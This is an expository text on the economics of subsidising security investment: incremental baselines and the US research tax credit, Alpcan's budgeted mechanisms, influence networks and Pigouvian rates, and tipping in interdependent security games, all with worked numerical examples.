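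The usual substitute is the unit's past investment, which gives the unit a reason to invest less now. Suppose the manager pays unit 1 a rate of 2 on any increase over the previous year. Without the subsidy, the unit would invest 0.30 every year. If it alternates between 0.10 and 0.50 instead, it spends the same over two years and collects a subsidy of 2 × 0.40 = 0.80. The uneven protection reduces its private benefit by about 0.53, so it gains about 0.27 overall. The manager gets no extra investment, and the unit is poorly defended every other year.

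Economists found this pattern in theory soon after the United States adopted such a scheme for research. Hollander, Haurie and L'Ecuyer, in *Ratchet Effects and the Cost of Incremental Incentive Schemes*, showed that rewarding a firm for exceeding its own past spending causes its spending to rise and fall in cycles, and compared the scheme's defects to those of Soviet planning. Richardson and Wilkie (1995), in *Incremental R&D Subsidies*, found that under the firm's best plan, spending either cycles around the level it would have chosen without a subsidy or rises in small steps. They also showed that a flat-rate subsidy can be more efficient than an incremental one.

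The American research tax credit has used most of the available baselines. The first version, in 1981, paid 25 percent of research spending above the company's average for the previous three years. An additional dollar of spending earned 25 cents at once but raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which cut the credit by about 8 cents a year. A company that expected to qualify every year would therefore lose the full 25 cents over those three years, and gain only from having the money early.

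GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that the credit stimulated between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of research from 1981 to 1985 and cost $7 billion in tax revenue. GAO later put this at 15 to 36 cents of research per dollar of lost revenue. The estimate combines calculated price cuts with elasticities from other studies, so its accuracy depends on theirs, but the weak incentive follows from the credit's formula alone.

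In 1989, Congress switched to a fixed baseline tied to each company's ratio of research to sales in 1984–88. Companies could no longer change their baselines by cutting research, but the ratio soon had little to do with what a company would currently spend. By 2005, about 71 percent of claimants had historical baselines so low that a legal minimum of half their current spending applied instead. GAO estimated that more than half of the credit those claimants earned was a windfall. Companies with baselines above their spending had no incentive, and many companies could no longer find the 1980s records needed to support their claims.

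In 2006 Congress added an alternative with a moving baseline, equal to half of a company's average research spending over the previous three years. Under it, the loss of future credits cancels only half of the reward. In GAO's calculation, a company that raises its research spending by $1 million gains $91,000 after tax and loses $45,500 over the next three years. The incentive can be negative for a company that is below its baseline this year but expects to exceed it later, because more research now would only reduce its future credits.

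The Congressional Research Service concludes that, after four decades of adjustment, the credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit on all research, and that a flat rate of about 8.2 percent would cost about the same and have the same effect. Other governments have mostly stopped using baselines, and VoxEU describes a general trend towards schemes that subsidise research from the first euro. Laredo, Köhler and Rammer's review in *Fiscal Incentives for Business R&D* found that such schemes tend to bring in more additional research, though at a higher cost, and that paying only for increases does little in a recession, when few firms want to expand.

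A risk manager has one advantage over a tax authority, because a security project may last only a year or two. A baseline set before anyone announces the subsidy has no time to go out of date, and the units have no chance to lower it. But if the project is new, the units have never invested in it, so their historical baseline is zero and the manager again spends 44 percent of the budget on investment they would have made anyway. An unsubsidised trial period wouldn't help much, because a unit that guessed its purpose would deliberately invest less.

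Units might also move spending among themselves. When Congress created the research credit, it required related companies to claim as a single taxpayer. Otherwise, a group could shift research from a member with a high baseline to one with a low baseline and earn credit without doing more research. Two divisions of one company could do the same with security staff. Alpcan rules this out by assuming that each unit acts alone, but the divisions of a real company can cooperate.

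### What a manager can guarantee without knowing the units' costs

These comparisons all depend on invented benefit curves. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how badly a budgeted payment rule can do in the worst case. It is motivated by online platforms that pay people for videos or data. The platform has a fixed budget, and each contributor has a private cost and decides whether to take part. The total value of the contributions may have diminishing returns, so that a newcomer adds less when many others have already joined.

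They studied a rule that pays each participant

budget × (participant's marginal contribution) ÷ (total value)

Here a participant's marginal contribution is the value that would be lost if it left. When F is a weighted sum, Alpcan's rule gives the same formula. The rate p_i is γ_i/λ, and λ equals F/B, so the payment p_i x_i is B × γ_i x_i/F. Unit 1 gets 64 percent of the budget because it supplies 64 percent of F.

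They first proved that this rule always has an equilibrium as long as every contributor's cost is below the budget. The proof multiplies the total value by a factor of (1 − cost/budget) for each participant. A contributor gains by joining or leaving exactly when the move raises this product (apart from a technicality when the total value is zero). Because there are only finitely many combinations of participants, the product can't keep rising, so the moves eventually stop at an equilibrium. However, the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of contributors.

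The second result is that if each cost is small compared with the budget, every equilibrium achieves at least about half of what a manager who knew all the costs could achieve with the same money. If the largest cost is a tenth of the budget, that share is at least 47 percent. The guarantee holds because contributors stay out only when they would add little for their cost. Even if all the absent contributors the manager would have chosen joined, they could add only about as much value as the participants already provide.

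No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half the value that a manager who knew the costs could get. Suppose the budget is 110 and there are twenty contributors of equal value, ten with no costs and ten with costs of 10.5 each. A manager who knew this could get all twenty to participate by paying the second ten their costs, 105 in total. A manager who didn't know the costs and treated equal contributors equally could offer an eleventh participant at most 10, an eleventh of the budget. The second ten would therefore stay out, and half the value would be lost. Anagnostides and colleagues show that treating contributors unequally doesn't remove the limit.

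Paying subsidies in proportion to the Shapley value is a popular but less reliable alternative. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain, credits each participant with its average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Paying this way seems fairer and uses up the whole budget, but it can leave no stable outcome. In the paper's example with four contributors, someone wants to join or leave whichever group forms.

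The guarantee gets much weaker when individual contributors are expensive. If one contributor's costs can reach or exceed the budget, any fixed rule can achieve as little as 1/√(n−1) of the best result among n contributors, or a tenth if there are 101. Choosing at random between the marginal-contribution rule and a single prize for the most valuable participant guarantees one third of the best result on average, provided that indifferent contributors do what the manager would like.

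Unlike these contributors, Alpcan's units choose how much to invest and get some benefit of their own. The first difference matters a great deal in the worst case. When a single contributor can supply any selection from m items, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the guarantee under any fixed rule shrinks in proportion to m, and that even under a random rule it shrinks at least with the logarithm of m. Their proofs allow any pattern of costs, however, and Alpcan's smooth curves are much easier for the manager to handle.

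In the six-unit example, a manager who knew every private benefit could offer each unit just enough to make a larger investment worthwhile and pay nothing for investment it would make anyway. More investment by unit i would then cost the manager only β_i − U_i', which is the rate p_i, so Alpcan's condition is exactly right for this manager. F would reach about 1.84, more than any proportional rates could achieve, because such offers make the units spend more of their own money. Without that knowledge, Alpcan's rule achieves 1.17, which is 64 percent as much.

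## What changes when one unit's security protects the others?

The six units in Alpcan's example gain nothing from one another's security, so the subsidies serve only the project. Real units often protect one another. When one division cleans malware off its computers, the divisions that share its network are safer too. A subsidy can then also make a unit take account of the protection it gives to others. Subsidizing one unit may also change how much the others invest.

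### The influence matrix

Alpcan describes these spillovers with a table of numbers, the influence matrix W. The entry w_ij, in row i and column j, is the amount of protection that unit i gets from each unit of investment by unit j. It ranges from 0, for no effect, to 1, when j's investment protects i as well as i's own would. The entries on the diagonal are all 1. Adding up a unit's own investment and its share of everyone else's gives its effective investment:

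x_i^e = x_i + Σ w_ij x_j (summing over the other units j), or x^e = Wx for all units at once

A unit's private benefit now depends on its effective investment, which is its own investment plus the value it gets from the other units' investments. When two units each get half the value of the other's investment, both influences are 0.5. If unit 1 then invests 0.2 and unit 2 invests 0.4, unit 1's effective investment is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and unit 2's is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Influence need not be mutual. A mail filter at headquarters may protect every branch, while a branch's door locks don't protect headquarters.

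Alpcan calls this a first-order approximation and argues that a manager rarely has the information for anything finer. It assumes that a neighbour's investment can replace a unit's own at a fixed rate. If every influence is 1, only total investment matters, and the model becomes Varian's city wall. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, studied the same model with a wider range of influences, including negative ones, where a neighbour's investment leaves a unit less safe because attackers turn to the softer target. Alpcan's model doesn't allow negative influences.

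### Alpcan's welfare-maximising mechanism

Alpcan's other mechanism is for a manager with no project to promote, who wants the sum of the units' private benefits, instead of F, to be as large as the budget allows. The Lagrange method leads to a condition like the earlier one, with the marginal contribution to F replaced by the extra benefit to all units together:

λp_i = Σ w_ji U_j' (summing over all units j, including i)

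Here U_j' is unit j's marginal private benefit from effective investment. The order of the subscripts matters, because w_ji measures what unit i does for unit j.

The manager seems to need every unit's marginal benefit, which the units have reasons to misreport. Alpcan's way round this is to work it out from their choices. Unit j stops investing where its marginal benefit equals its cost after the subsidy, β_j − p_j. A unit that pays 3 for each unit of investment, gets 1 back and chooses to stop there must value the last bit of investment at 2. The manager already knows the cost and the rate, so nobody has to ask the unit anything. Putting β_j − p_j in place of U_j' gives λp = Wᵀ(β − p), which rearranges to

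p = (Wᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Wᵀβ

Wᵀ is the influence matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so that row i lists what unit i does for the others instead of what it gets from them. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix inverse is necessary because the rates depend on one another: a high rate for unit 2 lowers its marginal benefit, which lowers the value of the protection that unit 1 gives it. (Alpcan's line before the formula has the wrong subscript on the cost and the rate, but the formula itself is right.)

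In each round the manager observes the investments and costs, estimates W, adjusts λ to the budget as before, and computes new rates. The manager has to know which units protect which others and by how much, but no longer has to estimate contributions to a project.

The manager can infer a unit's marginal benefit exactly from its choices only if the unit has settled at its best positive investment. In the two-unit example, if each unit has a benefit of ln x^e and a cost of 3, and both start at Alpcan's initial investment of 0.5 and rate of 0.3, their marginal benefit is 1.33, but the manager would infer 2.7. The error disappears as the units adjust, but it persists for a unit that has stopped investing because its neighbours protect it so well. The manager can tell only that such a unit's marginal benefit is at most β − p.

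### What the objective leaves out

The sum of private benefits leaves out the cost of the investments. Alpcan describes maximising this sum as maximising social welfare, but economists normally define welfare as benefits minus costs, as Naghizadeh and Liu do.

In the simplest case, there are no spillovers between units, so W is the identity matrix. The formula then simplifies to p_i = β_i/(1 + λ), which gives the six units the equal percentage discount described earlier. With a budget of 3, the extra investment costs 3.00 but raises the units' private benefits by only 2.18, so the organisation loses 0.82. The best subsidy here is zero, because each unit already weighs its full benefit against its full cost without one.

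The objective is defensible if headquarters can't use the budget for anything else. Spending it then costs the organisation nothing, and 2.18 of extra benefit, for no more of the units' own money, is better than none. But for a manager who could return unspent money, the mechanism has no stopping point. It always spends the whole budget, because more investment always raises the sum of benefits.

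### The efficient subsidy rate

Counting the costs leads to a different rate. The organisation's net value is the sum of the private benefits less the full cost of the investments:

Σ U_j(x_j^e) − Σ β_j x_j

Subsidies don't appear in it, because they only move money from the manager to the units. Net value is highest when a little more investment by unit i brings all the units together exactly what it costs:

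U_i' + Σ w_ji U_j' = β_i (summing over the other units j)

Unit i, left to choose at rate p_i, stops where U_i' = β_i − p_i. The two conditions agree if

p_i = Σ w_ji U_j' (summing over the other units j)

The efficient subsidy rate therefore equals the marginal benefit to the other units. Economists call such a payment a Pigouvian subsidy, after Arthur Pigou. If a unit's security doesn't protect any other unit, its efficient rate is zero, however much the unit itself benefits.

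In the two-unit example without a subsidy, each unit wants an effective investment of 1/3, where its marginal benefit equals the marginal cost of 3. Part of that comes from the other unit's investment, so each invests 0.222. At the efficient outcome, each invests 0.333 and has an effective investment of 0.5. The marginal benefit of unit 1's investment is then 2 to unit 1 and half that, or 1, to unit 2, for a total equal to the marginal cost of 3. The efficient subsidy rate is 1, and the total subsidy for both units is 2/3.

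With two identical units, Alpcan's formula gives p = 4.5/(1.5 + λ), where λ is set so that spending equals the budget. The formula gives the efficient rate only when the budget is exactly 2/3.

| Budget | Subsidy rate | Investment by each unit | Change in net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.278 | +0.11 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.333 | +0.14 |
| 1.53 | 1.60 | 0.476 | 0 |
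| 3.00 | 2.08 | 0.722 | −0.64 |

Net value peaks at a small subsidy budget and then falls. With a budget above about 1.53, the two units and the manager together are worse off than with no subsidy. At the peak, the subsidy costs 0.67. The units' own spending stays the same, so the subsidy pays for all the extra investment, which raises their benefits by 0.81 and leaves a modest net gain of 0.14.

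A small change repairs the formula. If the manager maximises net value within the budget, the same steps give

p = (Wᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Wᵀ − I)β

The only difference is the subtraction of I, which removes the benefit each unit gets from its own investment. Without spillovers, Wᵀ − I is zero and so are the subsidies. If the budget exceeds the total cost of the efficient subsidies, λ falls to zero and the rest is left unspent, so a manager with a budget of 3 would pay the two units 0.67 in total and have 2.33 left. This only works if λ can fall, as it can in the standard version of the adjustment rule. When the budget is too small to pay the efficient rates, the repaired formula still has the original derivation's weakness of holding each rate fixed while the investment varies.

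With λ at zero, the formula reduces to p = β − (Wᵀ)⁻¹β, which doesn't include the units' benefits. Naghizadeh and Liu reach the same result by showing that at an efficient outcome each unit's marginal benefit equals a modified cost, (Wᵀ)⁻¹β, which is lower for a unit that has more influence on others. A manager who knew the costs and the influence matrix could therefore announce the efficient rates without any rounds of adjustment, provided every unit still invests something. Errors in W cause modest errors in the rates. If the manager took the influence in the two-unit example to be 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, the rate would be 0.86 or 1.13 instead of 1.

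Alpcan's formula has another fault, which doesn't show when units are identical. It can match the efficient rates only if λp = β, so every unit's efficient subsidy has to be the same percentage of its cost. Units with different positions in an organisation won't meet that condition. For example, in a chain of three units, unit 2 exchanges protection with units 1 and 3, with influences of 0.3, and units 1 and 3 have no direct link. Costs and benefits are as before. The efficient subsidies cost 1.04, and Alpcan's formula has the same budget in the table.

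| | Rates (units 1, 2, 3) | Investments (units 1, 2, 3) | Total investment | Change in net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.16, 0.28 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Efficient rates | 0.44, 1.54, 0.44 | 0.23, 0.55, 0.23 | 1.00 | +0.23 |
| Alpcan's formula | 0.92, 1.09, 0.92 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.39 | 1.08 | +0.15 |

Unit 2, in the middle, protects units 1 and 3, and its efficient subsidy rate is three and a half times theirs. Alpcan's formula gives all three units nearly the same rate because it also rewards each unit for protecting itself. It produces more investment than the efficient rates but only two thirds of the gain. Under the efficient rates, units 1 and 3 receive subsidies but invest less than they would with no subsidy, because unit 2 now protects them better and they need less protection of their own. The efficient rates would therefore fail a test that required every unit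 to invest more, even though they produce the larger gain.

The principle also applies to large groups. In *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, La (2017) modelled very large populations of agents connected at random, some with many more links than others. The best outcome for the whole population is an equilibrium of a game with slightly altered costs, and under a mild technical condition it is the only equilibrium. La presents the alteration as a penalty or tax, so units can either pay or receive money, and schemes financed by charges on the units raise separate questions.

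### When paying one unit leads another to cut back

Suppose the manager in the two-unit example pays unit 1 a rate of 1 and pays unit 2 nothing. Unit 1 now wants an effective investment of 0.5, while unit 2 still wants 1/3. Solving the two equations

x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 0.5 and 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 0.333

gives x₁ = 0.444 and x₂ = 0.111. Unit 1 doubles its investment and unit 2 halves its own. Economists call this crowding out. Of the 0.222 that unit 1 adds, the total keeps only half.

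Whether this is a waste depends on what the manager wants. Unit 2 is as well protected as before and has saved 0.333 in costs, so part of the subsidy to unit 1 has in effect gone to unit 2. Subsidizing one unit raises net value by 0.07, which is half the gain from the efficient rates for two thirds of the subsidy cost, so it is a poorer use of the money than subsidizing both.

A manager with a project is worse off, because the project may depend on unit 2's contribution and not just its safety. When unit 1 invests more, unit 2 cuts its investment by half as much, so F changes by γ₁ − 0.5γ₂ for each unit of investment added, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two business units' weights in the project. Alpcan's rule for F sets unit 1's subsidy rate using γ₁ alone. If unit 2 has more than twice unit 1's weight, subsidizing unit 1 makes the project worse.

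At a rate of 1.5, unit 1 invests 0.667 and unit 2 stops investing. Raising unit 1's rate makes unit 2 safer only beyond that point. Beyond it, a manager also can't correctly infer unit 2's marginal benefit from its choices. At a rate of 2, unit 1 invests 1 and unit 2 gets an effective investment of 0.5 without investing anything itself. Unit 2's marginal benefit is 2, but a manager who inferred it from cost and rate would put it at 3 and so overvalue unit 1's investment.

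Naghizadeh and Liu show that when units in a larger network can replace one another's investment, a rise in one unit's investment reduces its neighbours', which leads their own neighbours to invest more. In the chain of three, a rate of 1 for unit 1 alone raises its investment from 0.285 to 0.470 and lowers unit 2's from 0.163 to 0.102. Unit 3, which has no link with unit 1, raises its investment from 0.285 to 0.303 to make up for unit 2's cut.

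A manager can solve equations like these directly for a few units. For hundreds of units, *BRAID* trains a neural network on solved examples of the same kind of game. With logarithmic benefits, the network's predictions of investments are off by less than half a percent on average. Its predictions of how investments respond to a small change in a unit's cost, such as a subsidy, are off by 3 to 4 percent. Its predictions of how they respond to a change in one unit's influence on another are off by 11 to 14 percent.

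The amount of crowding out depends heavily on the assumption that a neighbour's investment replaces a unit's own at a fixed rate. One of the benefit functions in *BRAID* relaxes this assumption, so that one unit's effort only partly replaces another's. With that function at a middling setting (ρ = 0.5) and everything else as in the two-unit example, the units again start at 0.222 each. A subsidy rate of 1 for unit 1 raises its investment to 0.365, and unit 2 cuts its own only to 0.199, about a fifth of the earlier cut.

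In all these cases, though, a neighbour's investment gives a unit less reason to invest, as with Varian's idle builder. Each of the Be-Safe divisions has more reason to invest when the other does. An influence matrix of the kind Alpcan uses can't represent that reaction. A manager who applied one to such divisions would expect a subsidy to one division to be partly offset by the other investing less, when it could lead the other to invest too.

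### When there is more than one equilibrium

All these predictions assume that the units can settle on only one set of investments. Alpcan's condition for this uses a matrix of the rates at which each unit's marginal cost changes with each unit's investment. The sum of this matrix and its transpose must be positive definite (a matrix version of being greater than zero) at every set of investments the units could choose.

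For the linear influence model, Naghizadeh and Liu found a condition that is easier to check because it involves only W. The equilibrium is unique, whatever the units' benefits and costs, if and only if W is a P-matrix, which means that for every group of units, the matrix formed from their rows and columns of W has a positive determinant. For two units, the condition is w₁₂ × w₂₁ < 1. In their example, when two units have a mutual influence of 0.5, the only equilibrium is for each to invest 2/3. With an influence of 2, there are three equilibria: the first unit invests 1 and the second nothing, the second invests 1 and the first nothing, or both invest 1/3. A simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium, is that the influences on each unit add up to less than 1, so that no unit gets as much from all the others together as from itself.

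Since Alpcan's influences never exceed 1, two units pass the test unless each protects the other perfectly. Three units can fail it. If the influences in the chain are 0.8 instead, unit 2 gets more protection from its two neighbours combined than from its own effort, and the determinant for all three units is 1 − 2 × 0.8², or −0.28.

Without a subsidy, this chain still has only one equilibrium, in which units 1 and 3 invest 0.333 each and unit 2 invests nothing, relying on them. Subsidising unit 2 at a rate of 1 adds two more. In one, unit 2 invests 0.5 and its neighbours invest nothing. In the other, units 1 and 3 invest 0.238 each and unit 2 invests 0.119, but this equilibrium is unstable, because the slightest change sends the units towards one of the other two. The same rate might therefore cost the manager nothing or 0.5, depending on where the units start.

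If the units start from the equilibrium with no subsidy, a rate of 1 has no effect, because unit 2 already gets more protection from its neighbours than it would pay for. Unit 2 begins to invest only when the rate passes 1.125. Its neighbours then cut back, and unit 2 invests more to make up for that. This continues until unit 2 invests 0.533 and the others invest nothing. A tiny change in the rate thus makes the manager's spending jump from zero to 0.6, while total investment falls from 0.667 to 0.533. The jump resembles tipping, in which a change by a few units makes investing worthwhile for the rest, except that here unit 2's investment leads its neighbours to stop investing.

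### Changing more than the costs

A subsidy changes a unit's cost of investing but not the influence matrix. In *Interdependent Security Game Design over Constrained Linear Influence Networks*, Hasheminasab, Torkladani and Alpcan (2019) model a network owner who can adjust the players' costs, the influences between them, and the constraints on their investments to align their choices with an objective for the whole network. They also work out when such games have an equilibrium and when it is unique, and apply the methods to an example from practice.

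In the two-unit example, the manager might use the extra tools to raise the mutual influence from 0.5 to 1, say by having the units share their monitoring. Each unit would still want an effective investment of 1/3, so protection wouldn't improve, but the units could reach it with a total investment of 0.333 instead of 0.444. That would save 0.33, more than twice the gain from the efficient subsidy, so the change would be better than the subsidy if it cost less than the difference between the two. Full sharing also removes the guarantee of a single equilibrium, because any division of the 0.333 between the units is stable, including one in which a single unit pays for everything.

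A minimum investment rule could replace the subsidy. In the example, requiring each unit to invest at least 0.333 produces the efficient outcome without any payment, but Alpcan's original risk manager can't order units to invest.

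## When does subsidising a few units bring in the rest?

In Alpcan's model, a subsidy raises a unit's investment in small steps. But many security projects require a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a division connects its computers to the company's monitoring centre or whether an airline screens its bags. If each unit also has more reason to join when the others do, a small payment to one unit can change what all of them choose.

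### Two units that wait for each other

Take two units of the kind Kunreuther and Heal describe. Each has a 20 percent chance of a security failure of its own, which costs it 100. If the other unit is unprotected, there is also a 20 percent chance that trouble spreads from there and causes the same loss. A unit can suffer the loss only once. Security costs 18 and removes a unit's own risk, but does nothing against trouble from next door. Unit 1 therefore faces these expected costs:

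| | Unit 2 invests | Unit 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 invests | 18 | 38 |
| Unit 1 does not invest | 20 | 36 |

The 36 is 20 for unit 1's own risk plus 16 for contagion. Contagion adds only 16 because in one case in five the unit has already suffered the loss.

Unit 1 saves 2 by making the same choice as unit 2, whether that is to invest or to stay out. Both units investing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither investing. Both units prefer the first, which costs each of them 18 instead of 36, but neither can bring it about alone.

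A subsidy of just over 2 to unit 1 is enough to get both units to invest. Unit 1's cost falls below 16, the least that security can be worth to it, so it invests whatever unit 2 does. Unit 2 then invests without a subsidy, because security costs it 18 and is worth 20. The organisation's expected costs fall from 72 to 36.

A Pigouvian subsidy, set equal to the spillover, would be much higher. Unit 1's security saves unit 2 an expected loss of 20, so each unit would receive 20, more than the security costs. Heijmans (2023) treats coordination problems as a more complicated kind of externality than the ordinary kind such subsidies correct. In the two-unit game, both units already gain if they invest together, so the subsidy only has to remove the fear of investing alone.

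Subsidising both units equally doubles the total subsidy. An offer of 1.5 to each leaves each unit's cost at 16.5, so neither will invest first. To rule out the equilibrium in which neither invests, the manager would have to offer each unit just over 2.

If unit 1 trusts the manager, the manager might not have to pay at all. The manager could promise unit 1 just over 2 if it invests and unit 2 doesn't. Investing is then better for unit 1 whatever unit 2 does, so unit 2 invests too and no payment is due. An ordinary subsidy could also end once both units have invested, since unit 1 would lose 2 by dropping out. *The Role of Subsidies in a Social Network with Interconnected Risk* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) found that subsidising two players in a six-player laboratory game usually improved coordination.

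Tipping works in this game only if security costs between 16 and 20. Below 16, both units invest without a subsidy. Above 20, unit 2 does not invest even when unit 1 does, and each unit needs its own subsidy.

Whether subsidising a few units brings in the rest also depends on what the security protects against. If it also stops trouble from the neighbour, as a vaccination does, then with the same risks it is worth 20 to unit 1 when unit 2 is protected and 36 when unit 2 isn't. At a cost of 25, one unit invests and the other relies on it. A subsidy of just over 5 would get the second unit to invest, but it wouldn't lead any others to do so. Heal and Kunreuther give vaccination, and research that leaks to competitors, as cases where they don't expect tipping. A filter on a unit's own internet connection fits the two-unit game, but software that also blocks malware from a colleague's machine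 is closer to a vaccine, so subsidising it for a few units would not lead the rest to invest.

### How many units the manager has to pay

A unit that invests alone gains less when the firm has more units, because an accident in any of the others can still hurt it. Suppose the fictitious firm Be-Safe had six identical divisions instead of two. Each division that doesn't invest has a 20 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts the firm and costs every division 100. Investing is worth 20 to a division if all the others invest, and each one that doesn't cuts the remaining value by a fifth.

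| Other divisions that stay out | Value of investing | Subsidy needed if security costs 18 | Subsidy needed if security costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |

The manager works down the table, offering each division slightly more than the amount shown. The first division gets enough to invest even if the other five stay out. The next knows this, so it needs only enough to invest if the other four stay out, and so on. At a cost of 18, the manager has to pay five of the six divisions a total of 36.2, and only the last invests without a subsidy. At a cost of 12, paying three divisions a total of 11.0 brings in the other three.

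Equal payments would again cost much more, 68.7 and 32.7 in total, because every division would need the top amount. Even the more expensive of the two unequal schemes is good value, since six unprotected divisions expect to lose about 443 in total and six protected ones spend 108. But when the project costs 18 per division, nearly every division needs a subsidy, which is harder to fund from a fixed budget than persuading one or two leaders. The problem can grow with the organisation, as Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations a unit's incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected units rises.

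### Which units to pay

When units differ, some have more influence than others. In Heal and Kunreuther's example of three airlines, a bomb explosion causes a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 percent risk from their own bags, and security costs each of them 85. If airline 3 doesn't screen, it has a 25 percent chance of passing a bomb to each of the other two, while airlines 1 and 2 have only a 5 percent chance of passing one to each other.

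If nobody else invests, security is worth 71.25 to airline 1, which is less than it costs, so airline 1 stays out, and so does airline 2. If airline 3 invests, the value rises to 95 and both of them follow. (The paper gives 90 because it uses 10 percent instead of 5 at this step, but the outcome is the same.) Without airline 3, a manager would have to pay airlines 1 and 2 a total of 23.75 to invest, 13.75 to one and 10 to the other. Subsidising airline 3 instead is cheaper if it will invest for less than that.

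If airline 2's cost rises to 97, the airlines instead invest one after another, in a cascade. When airline 3 invests, airline 1 follows, but airline 2 does not, because security is worth only 95 to it. Once airline 1 has also invested, security is worth 100 to airline 2, so it invests too.

Heal and Kunreuther call a group of units a critical coalition if its investment can lead all the others to invest. They conclude that the smallest such coalition consists of the units that endanger the others most, provided each unit is equally likely to pass trouble to any other. They think this assumption is realistic for a company's divisions or a computer network. In *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (2007) they add that the smallest coalition is also the cheapest.

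Both conclusions need the units to be fairly alike in other ways. Otherwise, even if subsidising the most dangerous unit would bring in the rest, subsidising two less dangerous ones can cost less. Suppose airline 3, the most dangerous, has a 40 percent risk from its own bags and would have to pay 395 for security. Security is worth 361 to it if it invests alone and 400 if the others invest too. Subsidising airline 3 to go first costs 34, whereas subsidising airlines 1 and 2 costs 23.75 and brings in airline 3 without a subsidy.

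*Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) takes account of this. In its model of a technology that is worth more as more people adopt it, the best subsidies go to agents who affect others a lot but are little affected by them. Paying a unit to go first is expensive if most of its reluctance would disappear once the others had invested. Airline 3 meets only the first condition, because it endangers the others most, but their failure to invest also takes 39 off the value of its security, compared with about 29 for airline 1 or 2.

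Tipping can be easier when attackers choose their targets. Heal and Kunreuther consider terrorists who shift to airlines without screening as other airlines introduce it. Each airline that joins then raises the risk to the holdouts, which gives them another reason to follow.

### Impatient units and free security

The games so far take place in a single period. In *Myopic Agents and Interdependent Security Risks* (Bier and Gupta, 2005), attacks arrive at random over time. If a neighbour stays unprotected, a unit that invests will probably still suffer an attack eventually, through that neighbour. Its investment delays the attack, and the value of the delay depends on the unit's discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future losses.

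Let a be the yearly rate of direct attacks on each unit, q the chance that an attack on one spreads to the other, L the loss and r the discount rate. Investing is then worth

- aL / (a + r) if the other unit invests
- arL / ((a + qa + r)(qa + r)) if it doesn't

Suppose that each unit expects one direct attack in ten years, half of all attacks spread, the loss is 100 and security costs 24.

| Discount rate | Value if the other invests | Value if the other does not | Choice |
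|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9 | 10.4 | Invest only if the other does |
| 10% | 50.0 | 26.7 | Invest in any case |
| 25% | 28.6 | 20.8 | Invest only if the other does |
| 50% | 16.7 | 14.0 | Never invest |

A very impatient unit won't pay now to avoid losses later. A very patient one also hesitates, because postponing a loss by a few years means little to it. Bier and Gupta's main point is that an impatient unit can keep a more patient one from investing. With the units that have discount rates of 25 and 50 percent, for example, the more patient unit would invest if its partner did, but the partner stays out, so both go unprotected. A high discount rate isn't necessarily a mistake, since a firm close to bankruptcy has good reason to care mostly about the present.

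To get both units to invest, the manager can pay the impatient unit, the more reluctant of the two, just over 10.0. That unit then invests whatever the other does, and the other then invests without a subsidy. If the manager starts with the more willing unit instead, it takes 3.2 for that unit and then 7.3 for the impatient one, a total of 10.5. Starting with the impatient unit is slightly cheaper here and takes one payment instead of two.

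*Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game* (Zhuang and Bier, 2005) extends the model to any number of units and makes a general case for subsidising the reluctant ones. A third party, such as a government, gives some units free security and lets the others decide for themselves whether to invest. The units differ only in their discount rates, so each has the same influence on the rest.

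In their main example, reduced to six units, the units differ in how many others must invest before they will. Unit 6 will invest once one other unit does, unit 5 once two others do, and so on up to unit 2, which needs all five others. Unit 1 will never invest without a subsidy. If no unit is subsidised, none invests, because none will go first.

Free security for unit 1 starts a cascade. Unit 6 joins because one other unit is now protected, unit 5 joins because two are, and eventually all six invest. Free security for unit 6 achieves nothing more, because unit 5 still needs a second protected unit. In general, free security for unit i leaves 7 − i units protected. (The paper gives the total as i, but this contradicts its own result for unit 1.)

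All units have the same influence, so any recipient would start the cascade equally well if enough willing units were waiting. The choice of who gets free security affects only how far the cascade goes. Giving it to the willing units wastes money, because they would join and pay for it anyway. Alpcan's rule wastes money in the same way.

The advice fits free security better than partial subsidies, because providing free security costs the same whichever unit receives it. In the two-unit game with a loss of 100, suppose security costs the willing unit 18 and the reluctant one 30. Paying the reluctant unit to go first costs 14, and the willing one then invests without a subsidy. Paying the willing unit 2 and then the reluctant one 10 costs 12. A manager who can tailor the amounts should work out the total for each order of payment instead of always starting with the most reluctant unit.

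### Mistakes and the stability of the good outcome

Zhuang and Bier also measured the stability of each equilibrium, defined as the largest share of the other units that can switch without giving any remaining unit a reason to switch too. In their numerical example, 2,000 identical units face a loss of 1,000 and a security cost of 10, and each invests only if at least 800 others do. If all of them are investing, 1,199 can stop without giving the rest a reason to stop, so the stability is about 60 percent. The equilibrium in which nobody invests has a stability of 40 percent.

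Giving 400 units free security raises the stability of universal investment to 75 percent and lowers that of no investment to 25 percent. Giving it to 800 units, which would cost 8,000 at the units' own prices, makes universal investment the only possible outcome. If nobody invests, the units expect to lose about 907 each, or 1.8 million in total, at a discount rate of about 2 percent, which fits the example.

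Large systems need this help more. With the same risks and costs but more than 2,451 units, no unit would invest if none of the others did, whatever its discount rate.

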